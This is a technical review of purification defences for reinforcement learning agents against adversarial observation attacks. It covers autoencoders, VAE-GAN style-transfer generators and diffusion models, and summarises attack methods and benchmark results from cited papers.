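# Cleaning adversarial observations for reinforcement learning agents with autoencoders, style-transfer generators and diffusion models

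## Attacks on what an agent observes, and the idea of repairing the observation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Such agents have beaten people at Atari games and Go, and researchers also use them to control robots and cars. A trained agent chooses each action from what it observes, so anyone who can tamper with its camera images or sensor readings can make it fail, often with very small changes, without altering the agent or its surroundings.

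One defence repairs the observation before the agent acts on it. A purifier, a neural network that has learned what observations look like in normal operation, takes each observation from the sensors and maps it back towards normal before passing it to the agent. Researchers have built purifiers from autoencoders, generators that redraw an image in another style, and diffusion models, the kind of network used in much image-generating software. How well a purifier works depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it.

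### States, actions and returns

In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and each scores when the other misses. The state is the game's true condition at a given step, meaning where the paddles and ball are and which way the ball is moving. The actions are the agent's possible moves, mainly up and down. The agent receives a reward of +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. Its return is the sum of these rewards over a game, which ranges from −21 to +21. Most algorithms also discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, which makes the return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$.

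A policy, π, is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In Pong, moving up and moving down have nearly the same Q when the ball is at the far side of the screen, but their values differ more when the ball is about to reach the paddle, because the wrong move loses a point.

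A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q for every action from the pixels on the screen, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Other algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train a network that outputs the action itself, which suits simulated robots with continuous joint movements. A typical Atari network takes in the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Only a handful of these show the ball, but the network's output depends on all of them, and an attacker can slightly change every one.

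### The observation attack

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, gave the first demonstration on trained agents. They borrowed the fast gradient sign method from image classification, which computes the perturbation

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here x is the input, θ the network's weights, and J a loss that is small when the policy puts all its weight on the action it currently prefers. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises J. Each change has almost no effect alone, but the effects of thousands of them add up because they all push the output the same way. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more. That is less than one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image, so rounding the pixels to 8 bits, a crude form of purification, would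 undo it. Later experiments mostly allow larger changes. When Huang and colleagues limited the total change instead of the change per pixel, the best perturbation against a Pong agent added a fake ball below the real one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, the formal model of the attack that most later work uses. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state. The new model adds an attacker, and one step runs as follows.

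1. The environment is in the true state $s_t$, which the attacker sees.
2. The attacker picks a perturbed observation $\tilde s_t$ from a permitted set $B(s_t)$ and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent, which never sees $s_t$, draws its action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s_t)$.
4. The environment pays the reward for taking $a_t$ in $s_t$ and moves to a new state drawn from $p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$.

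The permitted set is usually $B(s) = \{\hat s : \lVert \hat s - s\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon\}$, so no pixel or state variable may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Budgets of 1/255 to 15/255 are common for images. The attacker changes neither the rewards nor the environment's dynamics, so it can harm performance only by influencing which actions the agent chooses.

A toy example from the same paper has three states and two actions, and the attacker may pass off any state as any other. The best policy for the unattacked game earns a discounted return of 100 from every state, and 0 under attack. A policy that flips a coin earns 50 in both cases, since it ignores what it observes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, among policies that use only the current observation, one that is best from every state need not exist. What they could do is bound the loss:

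$$\max_s \left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s), \pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big).$$

V and Ṽ are the expected returns without an attacker and under the strongest attacker, and $D_{TV}$ measures how much the action probabilities change, on a scale from 0 to 1. α is $2[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward, which is almost 20,000 times the largest reward when γ = 0.99. The bound is therefore informative only when the policy barely reacts to any permitted perturbation, but it still supports the right goal of keeping the action the same.

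### The attacks used as tests

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step several times, usually ten, and clips the result back into the permitted set after each step. The attacker can take the gradient from the policy or from Q. With Q, the attacker searches for an observation that makes the agent choose the action with the lowest value in the true state. At a budget of 1/255, ten-step PGD reduced an undefended DQN's score in the game Freeway from 34 to 0 and made an undefended DQN lose every point in Pong. Huang's group used an objective later named MinBest, which lowers the probability of the agent's best action. Tests on simulated robots often add two other attacks. The maximal action difference attack (MAD or MaxDiff) makes the action distribution as different as possible from the one in the true state. In robust Sarsa, the attacker learns its own smooth estimate of Q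 and then follows that estimate's gradient.

These attacks treat each step separately. An attacker who plans ahead can do worse damage by steering the agent, through a series of harmless-looking moves, into a position it cannot escape. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains such an attacker by reinforcement learning. With the agent's policy fixed, the agent and the environment together form a new decision process in which the attacker's action is the perturbation and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when describing this attack because a neural network only approximates the true optimum. On the simulated four-legged robot Ant, an undefended PPO agent scored 5,687 without an attack, 268 under the robust Sarsa attack and −872 under the learned attacker,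 which made it run the wrong way. The attacker needs to run the agent and observe the results, but it doesn't need gradients.

For image inputs this approach breaks down, since the attacker has to learn to output an entire image. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the job in two. In their attack, PA-AD, a "director" trained by reinforcement learning decides which way to push the policy; against a DQN this simply means naming the action the agent should be tricked into. An "actor" then uses gradients to compute a perturbation within the budget that has that effect. The director chooses among at most 18 Atari actions instead of among images. Their scores for undefended DQN agents show the difference:

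| Game | Budget ε | No attack | Random noise | MinBest | Learned attacker without the split | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

Random noise of the same size does little harm in three of the four games. The damage comes from the precise pattern of the perturbation, so a purifier may not need to restore every pixel if it disrupts that pattern.

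### Putting a purifier in front of the policy

A purifier $g$ cleans the perturbed observation $\tilde s$ before it reaches the policy, so the agent takes the action $\pi(g(\tilde s))$ instead of $\pi(\tilde s)$. Ideally $g(\tilde s)$ equals the true observation $s$, but it is enough that $\pi(g(\tilde s)) = \pi(s)$. The approach is appealing in practice because the policy can stay as it is. Someone who already has a good agent, perhaps an expensive one, can train $g$ on ordinary recorded observations and add it afterwards.

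Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, point out that adding bounded noise to the pixels of a game mostly produces pictures that the game could never draw. A purifier can try to repair such a picture by finding the closest valid state, meaning one that the environment can reach under some policy. This recovers the true state whenever valid states lie more than 2ε apart, where ε is the attacker's budget, because the true state is then the only valid one within ε of the perturbed observation. Pong comes close to meeting that condition, since moving the ball by one pixel changes a few pixels from background to full brightness, far more than a budget of a few grey levels allows. But a robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so a slightly wrong reading is usually a valid state too, and no purifier can correct it from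 that reading alone.

Zhang's group showed in 2021 that an agent facing a fixed attacker is in a partially observable decision process, where good play generally requires memory of past observations. In a small grid world where the attacker repeatedly drove the memoryless optimal policy into traps, a policy with eight memory states earned close to the full reward. Adding a purifier $g$ to a policy $\pi$ gives another policy acting on observations, $\pi(g(\cdot))$, so a purifier that looks at one observation at a time has the same limits as a memoryless policy.

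The main alternative is robust training, which changes how the policy itself learns. SA-DQN, from the 2020 paper by Zhang's group, adds a penalty whenever some perturbation within the budget could change the top-ranked action. WocaR-DQN, which Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, also estimates the lowest return an attacker could force and trains the policy to raise it. In the game BankHeist, with ε = 3/255, PA-AD reduced a plain DQN's score from 1,308 to 102, SA-DQN's from 1,245 to 489 and WocaR-DQN's from 1,220 to 754. ATLA, from the 2021 paper, trains the agent and a learned attacker in turn. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) note in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that this roughly doubles the experience needed, and they propose a way to avoid the extra interaction. ATLA's robustness also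 may not carry over to a new attack. The strongest ATLA agent on Ant scored 3,765 against the kind of attacker it had trained with, but 220 against PA-AD. An advantage of robust training, which Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) observe in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, is that SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN add no computation once deployed, since acting still takes a single pass through the network. A purifier adds computation to every decision, and its mistakes can lower clean performance, the reward the agent earns with the defence running and nobody attacking.

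### The generative models

An autoencoder's encoder compresses the input $x$ to a short code $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the input from $z$ as $\hat x$. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$ over normal observations. Because the code is short, it can hold only regularities that recur in the training data, and a perturbation that fits none of them tends to drop out. The autoencoder can also serve as a simple detector of attacked observations, since a large reconstruction error suggests an input unlike the training data. However, the compression can just as easily lose small details that matter, such as the ball in Pong.

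In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of the code. The network samples $z = \mu + \sigma\xi$, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise, and decodes z. The training loss includes a penalty for code distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. Together, the sampling and the penalty make nearby codes decode to similar images. The sampling also makes the output vary slightly between runs.

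A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. If the generator starts from an image instead of random noise, and a further loss term ties its output to that image's content, it becomes a style-transfer generator. When used to purify observations, it treats "attacked" and "normal" as two styles and converts images from the first to the second. Because the discriminator judges whether an image looks real, not whether it is accurate, the generator can in principle produce a realistic image with a ball in the wrong place.

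Diffusion models learn to remove noise. A fixed forward process corrupts a clean image $x_0$ over many small steps,

$$q(x_k \mid x_{k-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{1-\beta_k}\,x_{k-1},\ \beta_k I\big),$$

where $\beta_k$ sets how much Gaussian noise step k adds. A neural network $\xi_\theta(x_k, k)$ learns to predict the noise ξ in the corrupted image by minimising $\lVert \xi - \xi_\theta(x_k, k)\rVert^2$. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. To purify one, it starts from the perturbed observation, often with some extra noise on top, and runs only the last part of the reverse process. The extra noise drowns the attacker's pattern, and the denoising pulls the image back towards the training data. Too much noise erases the game as well, and every reverse step costs another pass through the network.

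### What the attacker knows

Nearly all the attacks above assume that the attacker has the policy's weights, but gradient attacks can work without them. Huang's group computed perturbations on a separately trained policy for the same game and found that they still harmed the target, though less than perturbations computed on the target itself. The harm was smaller still when the substitute policy had been trained with a different algorithm.

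Attackers also differ in how much they know about the purifier. An unaware attacker knows the policy but not that a purifier exists, so it computes perturbations to mislead $\pi(\tilde s)$ when the agent actually acts on $\pi(g(\tilde s))$. A partly informed attacker knows that there is a purifier but does not have its weights. It might train a stand-in on normal observations and hope that the perturbations carry over to the real purifier. An attacker with full knowledge has everything, including the purifier's gradients and any detector. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes this kind of attacker, with access to the policy, all deployed defences and the true state at every step.

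An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the purifier and targets the whole system. The most obvious kind computes gradients through the purifier. Hiding the purifier's weights does not prevent every adaptive attack, because a learned attacker that treats the agent as a black box can train against $\pi(g(\cdot))$ exactly as it would against $\pi$, provided it can run the defended agent often enough. A high score under an attack that ignores the purifier is therefore weak evidence of security, since that attack was designed for the undefended agent.

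## Autoencoders that clean one observation at a time

A plain autoencoder learns to copy its input, and a purifier that copied its input perfectly would pass the attacker's changes straight on to the policy. A denoising autoencoder learns to undo damage instead. Its trainer takes a clean observation $s_i$, damages it to make $\tilde s_i$, feeds the damaged version to the encoder $E$, and compares what comes out of the decoder $D$ with the clean original. Over N recorded observations the loss is

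$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert s_i - D(E(\tilde s_i))\rVert_2^2 .$$

Once the agent is running, the clean original is unavailable, but the network works without it. The network processes whatever observation $\tilde s$ the sensors deliver, and the policy acts on the output, $D(E(\tilde s))$.

Training the autoencoder requires choosing how to corrupt the observations it learns to clean. Random noise requires no knowledge of any attack, but it does agents little harm, so the autoencoder may learn to remove the wrong kind of perturbation. Perturbations computed by a real attack are closer to the threat, but training on them specialises the autoencoder to that attack and its perturbation budget.

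The network that minimises the squared loss outputs the average of all the clean observations that could have produced the damaged one, weighted by how likely each is. If a damaged reading is equally likely to have come from a joint angle of 10 or 14 degrees, the network outputs 12 degrees.

### From image classifiers to agents

The best-known early version, *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), protects image classifiers. It combines a detector, which rejects images that an autoencoder rebuilds badly, with a "reformer", an autoencoder that cleans the images the detector accepts. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) likens the reformer to an earlier autoencoder defence by Gu and Rigazio. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Meng and Chen trained the autoencoder to remove Gaussian noise of about six grey levels and used no adversarial images in training. The network had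 no layers that shrink the image, so without the noise it could have learned simply to copy its input.

MagNet worked well against attacks computed on the classifier alone. The strongest attack of the time reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. With MagNet, accuracy was 92% or more on handwritten digits and between 77.5% and 93.7% on CIFAR-10, depending on how the attack measured the size of its changes. These figures include rejected images as successes. An agent usually can't reject an observation, because it has to act at every step, so only the reformer carries over directly. Without an attack, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on digits and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen also found that an attack computed through the autoencoder always succeeded, and Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not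 Robust*, broke the defence without access to its weights.

A short conference talk, *Ignore the noise* (2018), proposed the same approach for reinforcement learning. Its attacker uses black-box models to make small changes to the input that worsen the agent's actions. Its defence rebuilds the true image before it reaches the agent's network. The published abstract reports no results. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, supplied detailed measurements and a theoretical account of when changing the input should help. They call the approach TIRL.

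### How much a purifier can save

The theory covers any transformation of the input. Suppose the agent sees $T_1(s)$ when nobody attacks and $T_2(\tilde s)$ under attack, and its policy draws actions from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(x)$ and fixed standard deviation σ. Suppose also that μ is K-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by a distance d moves the mean action by at most Kd. A limit on the lost return then follows in three steps.

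1. The total-variation bound that Zhang and colleagues proved compares a policy's action probabilities on true and perturbed observations. Their proof works for any two policies, so one of them can act on $T_1(s)$ and the other on $T_2(\tilde s)$:

$$\max_s\left[V_{\pi\circ T_1}(s)-\tilde V_{\pi\circ T_2}(s)\right]\le \alpha\max_s\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid T_1(s)),\pi(\cdot\mid T_2(\tilde s))\big).$$

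2. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation by another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence: $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. For two Gaussians with the same spread, $D_{KL}=\lVert\mu(x)-\mu(y)\rVert_2^2/2\sigma^2$, which gives $D_{TV}\le\lVert\mu(x)-\mu(y)\rVert_2/2\sigma$.

3. The Lipschitz condition replaces the distance between mean actions with K times the distance between inputs.

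Together these give

$$\max_s\left[V_{\pi\circ T_1}(s)-\tilde V_{\pi\circ T_2}(s)\right]\le\frac{\alpha K}{2\sigma}\max_s\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\lVert T_1(s)-T_2(\tilde s)\rVert_2 .$$

The TIRL paper's proof instead bounds the divergence by $LK\lVert s-\tilde s\rVert_2^2$, where $L=1/2\sigma^2$ in the notation here, but squaring the Lipschitz condition gives $LK^2$. The published constant is therefore too small whenever K is above 1. The paper also calls the constant independent of the policy, although K and σ are both properties of the policy. A policy that reacts sharply to its input, or acts with little randomness, gets a weaker guarantee. The agents in the paper's experiments vary σ from state to state, so the result does not strictly apply to them.

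An autoencoder added after training leaves the unattacked agent's input alone, so $T_1$ is the identity and $T_2$ is the purifier $g$. The triangle inequality then splits the distance in two:

$$\lVert s-g(\tilde s)\rVert_2\le\underbrace{\lVert s-g(s)\rVert_2}_{\text{error on clean input}}+\underbrace{\lVert g(s)-g(\tilde s)\rVert_2}_{\text{perturbation that survives}} .$$

Suppose a machine has four sensor readings. In normal operation, the first varies between −1 and 1 and the other three stay at 0. The attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1.

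| Purifier | Largest error on clean input | Largest surviving perturbation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: changes nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Constant: always returns four zeros | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Autoencoder: returns 0.97 times the first reading, then three zeros | 0.03 | 0.097 | 0.127 |

The identity makes no errors but lets the whole perturbation through, a distance of $\sqrt{4\times0.1^2}=0.2$. The constant map stops every attack, but it gives the agent the same output for every observation. The autoencoder in the last row keeps one number as its code and reproduces it with a 3% error. It removes every change to the three readings that never vary, but a change to the first reading gets through because it produces another valid state. Only earlier observations could reveal that change. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong,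 Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses an autoencoder that draws on them.

The autoencoder's advantage grows with the number of redundant readings. With 99 constant readings instead of three, the identity's figure rises to 1 while the autoencoder's stays at 0.127. An image has thousands of pixels that mostly follow from a few facts about the game, so images should suit autoencoders better than a robot's joint angles do.

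This bound is as loose a guarantee as the one it comes from. With K/2σ = 1, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it limits the loss for the autoencoder in the example to about 2,500, but no attacker could reduce the agent's return by more than 200. The distance would have to be below about 0.01 for the bound to fall below 200. In the TIRL experiments, the perturbation on the simulated robot Ant, which has 111 readings, could be up to 1.58 long.

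The bound depends on the worst perturbation in the permitted set, but training a denoising autoencoder minimises its average error over the perturbations in its training data. The autoencoder can therefore have a low training loss and still respond badly to a perturbation that the training attack never produced.

### Rounding as a rival

If the agent also learns to act on transformed input, the transformation only has to map $s$ and $\tilde s$ to nearly the same output, and does not have to recover the true state. The TIRL paper compares autoencoders with two methods of this kind. Bit-depth reduction rounds each reading to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. Vector quantization replaces the entire set of readings with the closest entry in a codebook, a list of typical states that K-means clustering builds during training. The codebooks held 100,000 to 500,000 entries.

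For these methods, the bound leaves out any performance the agent loses to the transformation itself. When the same transformation is applied on both sides, a constant map makes the right-hand side zero, but the left-hand side then compares a blind agent, which receives the same input whatever it observes, with itself. Only an experiment can show whether the agent still performs well without an attacker.

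The experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agent controls a four-legged robot in Ant, a one-legged robot in Hopper and a two-legged robot in Walker2d. It balances a pole in Inverted Pendulum and moves an arm to a target in Reacher. To train the autoencoder, Luu and colleagues took states from the agent's stored experience and perturbed them with a PGD attack on Q, so the agent never had to run under attack to produce training data. Training the denoiser took 15 to 20 minutes.

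The table shows average returns against PA-AD, an attack that combines a learned director with gradients. Each cell for a defended agent gives the return with no attack, then under an attack that does not account for the transformation, then under an adaptive attack with access to it. The undefended agent faces only one kind of attack.

| Task (budget ε) | No defence | Autoencoder | Bit-depth reduction | Vector quantization |
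|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (0.15) | 6,859 / −962 | 6,002 / 1,384 / −154 | 6,543 / 899 / 719 | 4,785 / 4,569 / 4,103 |
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,476 / 1,028 | 3,195 / 1,499 / 1,176 | 3,516 / 1,774 / 1,521 | 3,253 / 2,997 / 2,634 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 6,242 / 1,782 | 6,211 / 3,280 / 3,011 | 6,266 / 5,968 / 4,019 | 5,455 / 5,211 / 5,193 |
| Inverted Pendulum (0.3) | 1,000 / 188 | 1,000 / 489 / 248 | 1,000 / 789 / 223 | 1,000 / 703 / 597 |
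| Reacher (1.0) | −3.7 / −21.4 | −3.7 / −14.9 / −15.9 | −3.8 / −17.3 / −19.9 | −4.5 / −14.1 / −14.9 |

Without an attack, the autoencoder lowered the return by about 12% on Ant and 8% on Hopper, where the difference is within the variation between runs, and by almost nothing on the other tasks. It helped against the unaware attack on every task but seldom came close to restoring normal performance, even against the attack it had trained on. On Ant, the PGD attack on Q cut the undefended agent's return to 370, and the autoencoder raised this only to 1,956, although the attack budget was the same as in training. Under random noise, the agent scored slightly lower with the autoencoder than without it on four of the five tasks.

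Under adaptive attack, much of the benefit disappeared. Averaged over the no-attack condition and all five attacks in the study, the agent scored about the same with the autoencoder as with no defence on Ant, Hopper and Inverted Pendulum, though some benefit remained on Walker2d and Reacher. In the worst cases, the purifier lowered the agent's score. Under the maximal action difference attack on Inverted Pendulum, the undefended agent scored 638. With the autoencoder, it scored 949 when the attacker was unaware of the defence and 386 when the attacker was adaptive. With a variational autoencoder, it scored 245 against the adaptive attacker. Luu and colleagues attribute the decline to the denoiser being a neural network itself, which lets the attacker follow its gradient. In terms of the bound, $g$ can stretch some perturbations as well as shrink others, and an adaptive attacker looks for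 the ones it stretches.

Bit-depth reduction did well on Walker2d and badly on Ant, probably because the attack budget was larger relative to the rounding step on Ant. On Walker2d, the rounded values were 0.1 apart and the budget was 0.05, so an attacker could move a reading by at most one step. On Ant, the values were 0.05 apart and the budget was 0.15, enough to move every reading by three steps. Wider steps would have blocked more of the attack but also hidden more of the state from the agent.

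Vector quantization performed best under adaptive attack on all five tasks, but it lost 30% of the clean return on Ant and 13% on Walker2d. Its robustness may also be overstated. A small change to the input usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has to use an approximation. On Reacher, the maximal action difference attack reduced the return to −19.0 when the attacker ignored the quantizer, but only to −15.8 when the attacker took it into account. The adaptive attacker could have used the simpler attack too, so the adaptive attack was not finding the best perturbations available.

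SAC-SA is a robust training method that applies the smoothness penalty from SA-DQN to the same algorithm. Averaged over Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, with and without attacks and with adaptive attackers, the returns were 2,760 for no defence, 2,879 for the autoencoder, 4,196 for SAC-SA and 4,216 for vector quantization. The last two are practically equal, but on Ant without an attack SAC-SA scored 6,626 and vector quantization 4,785, so SAC-SA is the better choice there for someone who expects attacks to be rare.

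The methods also differ in speed. Fifty episodes of Ant took 91 seconds without a defence, 92.5 with the autoencoder and 109.5 with vector quantization, which also doubled training time to about 10.5 hours per million steps. Searching a codebook of whole states would be even slower for images. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by giving each reading or pixel its own small codebook, with 8 or 16 values for robots and four for Atari games. Training on Walker2d then took only about 5% longer. The method is similar to bit-depth reduction, except that the values are concentrated where the data are instead of being evenly spaced.

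In Freeway, ten-step PGD at a budget of 5/255 reduced an undefended agent's score from 33.9 to 0. Rounding each pixel to one of four learned values kept the score at 28.1, and evenly spaced values did almost as well, at 27.8. Learning the values mattered more in Pong, where at the same budget the agent scored 20.4 with learned values and 14.7 with evenly spaced ones, out of a possible 21. Rounding erases any change that doesn't move a pixel across the boundary between two levels, and most pixels in these games are probably far from a boundary. Doubling the budget to 10/255 lowered the Pong score with learned values to −20.3. RADIAL, a robust training method, scored −20.8 on its own at that budget, but combining the two methods kept the full 21 points.

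These experiments also give the bound some empirical support. On Walker2d, Hopper and Reacher, the distance between the clean and perturbed inputs after quantization had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.99 with the share of performance lost. Both would tend to rise with the attacker's budget anyway, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper derives the same bound as the TIRL paper and makes the same mistake with the Lipschitz constant.

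### Losing the ball

Images contain more redundancy than robot readings, but a loss that averages over pixels weights each object by its size, and the most important object on the screen may be tiny. Suppose the ball in Pong covers four of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 frame, at full brightness on a black background. Deleting it adds 4/7,056, or about 0.0006, to the mean squared error. An error of six grey levels across the entire frame adds about as much, and a person would barely notice it. Training therefore does little to make a network with a short code encode the ball.

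The squared loss makes this worse because it is minimized by averaging the possible images. If the code narrows the ball's position down to ten equally likely places that don't overlap, the best output under this loss shows ten faint balls, each at a tenth of full brightness, which is unlike any image the policy was trained on.

By the distance measure used in the bound, losing the ball is a bigger error than a small attack. Deleting four bright pixels moves the frame by a distance of 2, while changing all 7,056 pixels by 1/255 moves it by 0.33. A purifier that removes both the attack and the ball therefore gives the agent a frame that is further from the true one than the attacked frame was.

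Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran into this problem for a different reason. They wanted to generate game situations that expose an agent's flaws, and for that they needed a VAE that could draw convincing frames. They trained it on 10,000 frames per game, with a code of 100 numbers, and changed the loss in two ways. First, they weighted each pixel's error by how strongly that pixel influences the agent:

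$$\mathcal L_p=\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-\hat s_i)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{|\partial\pi/\partial s_i|}{\sum_j|\partial\pi/\partial s_j|},$$

where $\hat s$ is the rebuilt frame and the gradients come from guided backpropagation, a technique for highlighting the parts of an image that drive a network's output. In the submarine game Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and nearby enemies. Second, they added a term $\lVert A(s)-A(\hat s)\rVert_2^2$, where A is the agent's output, such as its Q-values. This penalises any rebuilt frame that the agent would judge differently from the original. The VAE's usual penalty on the code stayed in place.

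To test the result, they let each agent play while seeing only rebuilt frames. The scores are averages over 20 runs.

| What the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Frames rebuilt by a plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Frames rebuilt with pixel weights only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Frames rebuilt with the full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, an agent that won on real frames lost on the plain VAE's reconstructions, even with no attacker. Rupprecht and colleagues attribute this to the ball, which the ordinary loss mostly ignores. Adding pixel weights to the loss recovered about half of the lost points, and adding a term for the agent's output recovered the rest. The full loss worked less well in Q*bert, where the agent still scored less than half of what it scored on real frames.

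Using this loss in a purifier would make the approach less convenient. Both changes need the policy's gradients during training, so a new policy would need a new purifier. The loss might also make the purifier less robust, but these experiments could not test that because they involved no attacks. It preserves detail where the policy is most sensitive, which is also where an attacker's changes do the most damage, so an autoencoder that accurately reproduces a faint ball may also reproduce a fake one.

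## Style-transfer generators, at test time and in training

When a denoising autoencoder cannot locate the ball in Pong, it draws several faint ones. A style-transfer generator has to draw a single bright ball, because its discriminator soon learns to classify frames with faint copies as fake, since no real frame contains them.

Hu and Sun (2021) use a style-transfer generator to purify observations in *RL-VAEGAN*. They treat clean and attacked observations as two styles of the same content. The content is the state of the game, and the style is whatever the attack adds to the picture.

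### From the attacked style to the clean one

RL-VAEGAN combines a VAE with a generative adversarial network. Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017) developed this combination for ordinary images in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*. Their method, UNIT, can change the style of an image while keeping its content, for example by turning a daytime street scene into a night scene. Each style has its own encoder E, decoder G and discriminator D. If c is the clean style and a is the attacked style, UNIT's design would purify an observation as follows.

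1. The encoder $E_a$ turns the attacked observation $\tilde s$ into a code z, which should describe the content alone.
2. The decoder for the other style, $G_c$, draws a clean-looking picture from z.
3. The policy acts on that picture, so the purifier is $g(\tilde s) = G_c(E_a(\tilde s))$.

The second step works only if $G_c$ can read a code that $E_a$ wrote. UNIT therefore assumes that two pictures with the same content have the same code, whatever their style, and that each decoder can recover its own picture from it:

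$$E_c(s) = E_a(\tilde s) = z,\qquad G_c(z) = s,\qquad G_a(z) = \tilde s .$$

To encourage matching pictures to get matching codes, the two encoders share the weights of their last layers and the two decoders share those of their first layers, which are the layers closest to the code. The outer layers, which process pixels, stay separate. Sharing weights does not guarantee that the codes match, so training also relies on the losses to align them.

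| Loss | What it compares | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | $s$ with $G_c(E_c(s))$, and $\tilde s$ with $G_a(E_a(\tilde s))$ | Makes each code hold enough to redraw its picture |
| Code penalty | The distribution of codes with a standard Gaussian | Keeps both styles' codes in the same region and makes fine detail costly to store |
| Adversarial | Redrawn pictures with real pictures in the target style | Makes attacked observations look clean after translation, and the reverse |
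| Cycle | $\tilde s$ with its copy after a trip to the clean style and back, and likewise for $s$ | Keeps content from disappearing in translation |

Networks that copied their input would bring the reconstruction and cycle losses close to zero without removing the perturbation. The code penalty would discourage copying a little, but the incentive to remove the perturbation comes mainly from the adversarial loss, which depends on how well the discriminator recognises attacked frames. This should be easy in Pong, where a gradient attack speckles a uniform background, but a change of one or two grey levels is much harder to detect in a camera image, which already contains sensor noise.

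The cycle loss can work against purification because it rewards the networks for reconstructing the attacked observation after the round trip, including the attacker's perturbation. If the clean-style picture contains no trace of the perturbation, $G_a$ has to reconstruct it from the content alone. This is possible in principle for the fast gradient sign method, which always computes the same perturbation for the same frame and policy, but impossible when an attack can produce several perturbations for one frame, as PGD does when it starts from a random point. The networks can then lower the loss by leaving a trace of the perturbation in the supposedly clean picture.

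*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports this behaviour in a related network, which drew maps from aerial photographs and then redrew the photographs from the maps. The network hid details of each photograph in the map as a pattern that people could hardly see. For small attacks, the incentive to do this is weak, because removing a perturbation of 1/255 adds at most 0.004 per pixel to the cycle loss, compared with up to 0.059 for a perturbation of 15/255.

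UNIT also learns from unmatched pictures, such as daytime photographs of some streets and night photographs of others, so its training data doesn't show which picture corresponds to which. In a game with two equally common frames, one with the ball high and one with it low, a generator could turn every attacked high ball into a clean low ball and every attacked low ball into a clean high one, as long as the return trip swapped them back. All the outputs would look real and all the round trips would succeed, but the agent would move the wrong way every time. None of the four losses forbids this swap, though it is unlikely when the attacked frame is almost identical to the clean one, because leaving the ball in place is much easier to learn.

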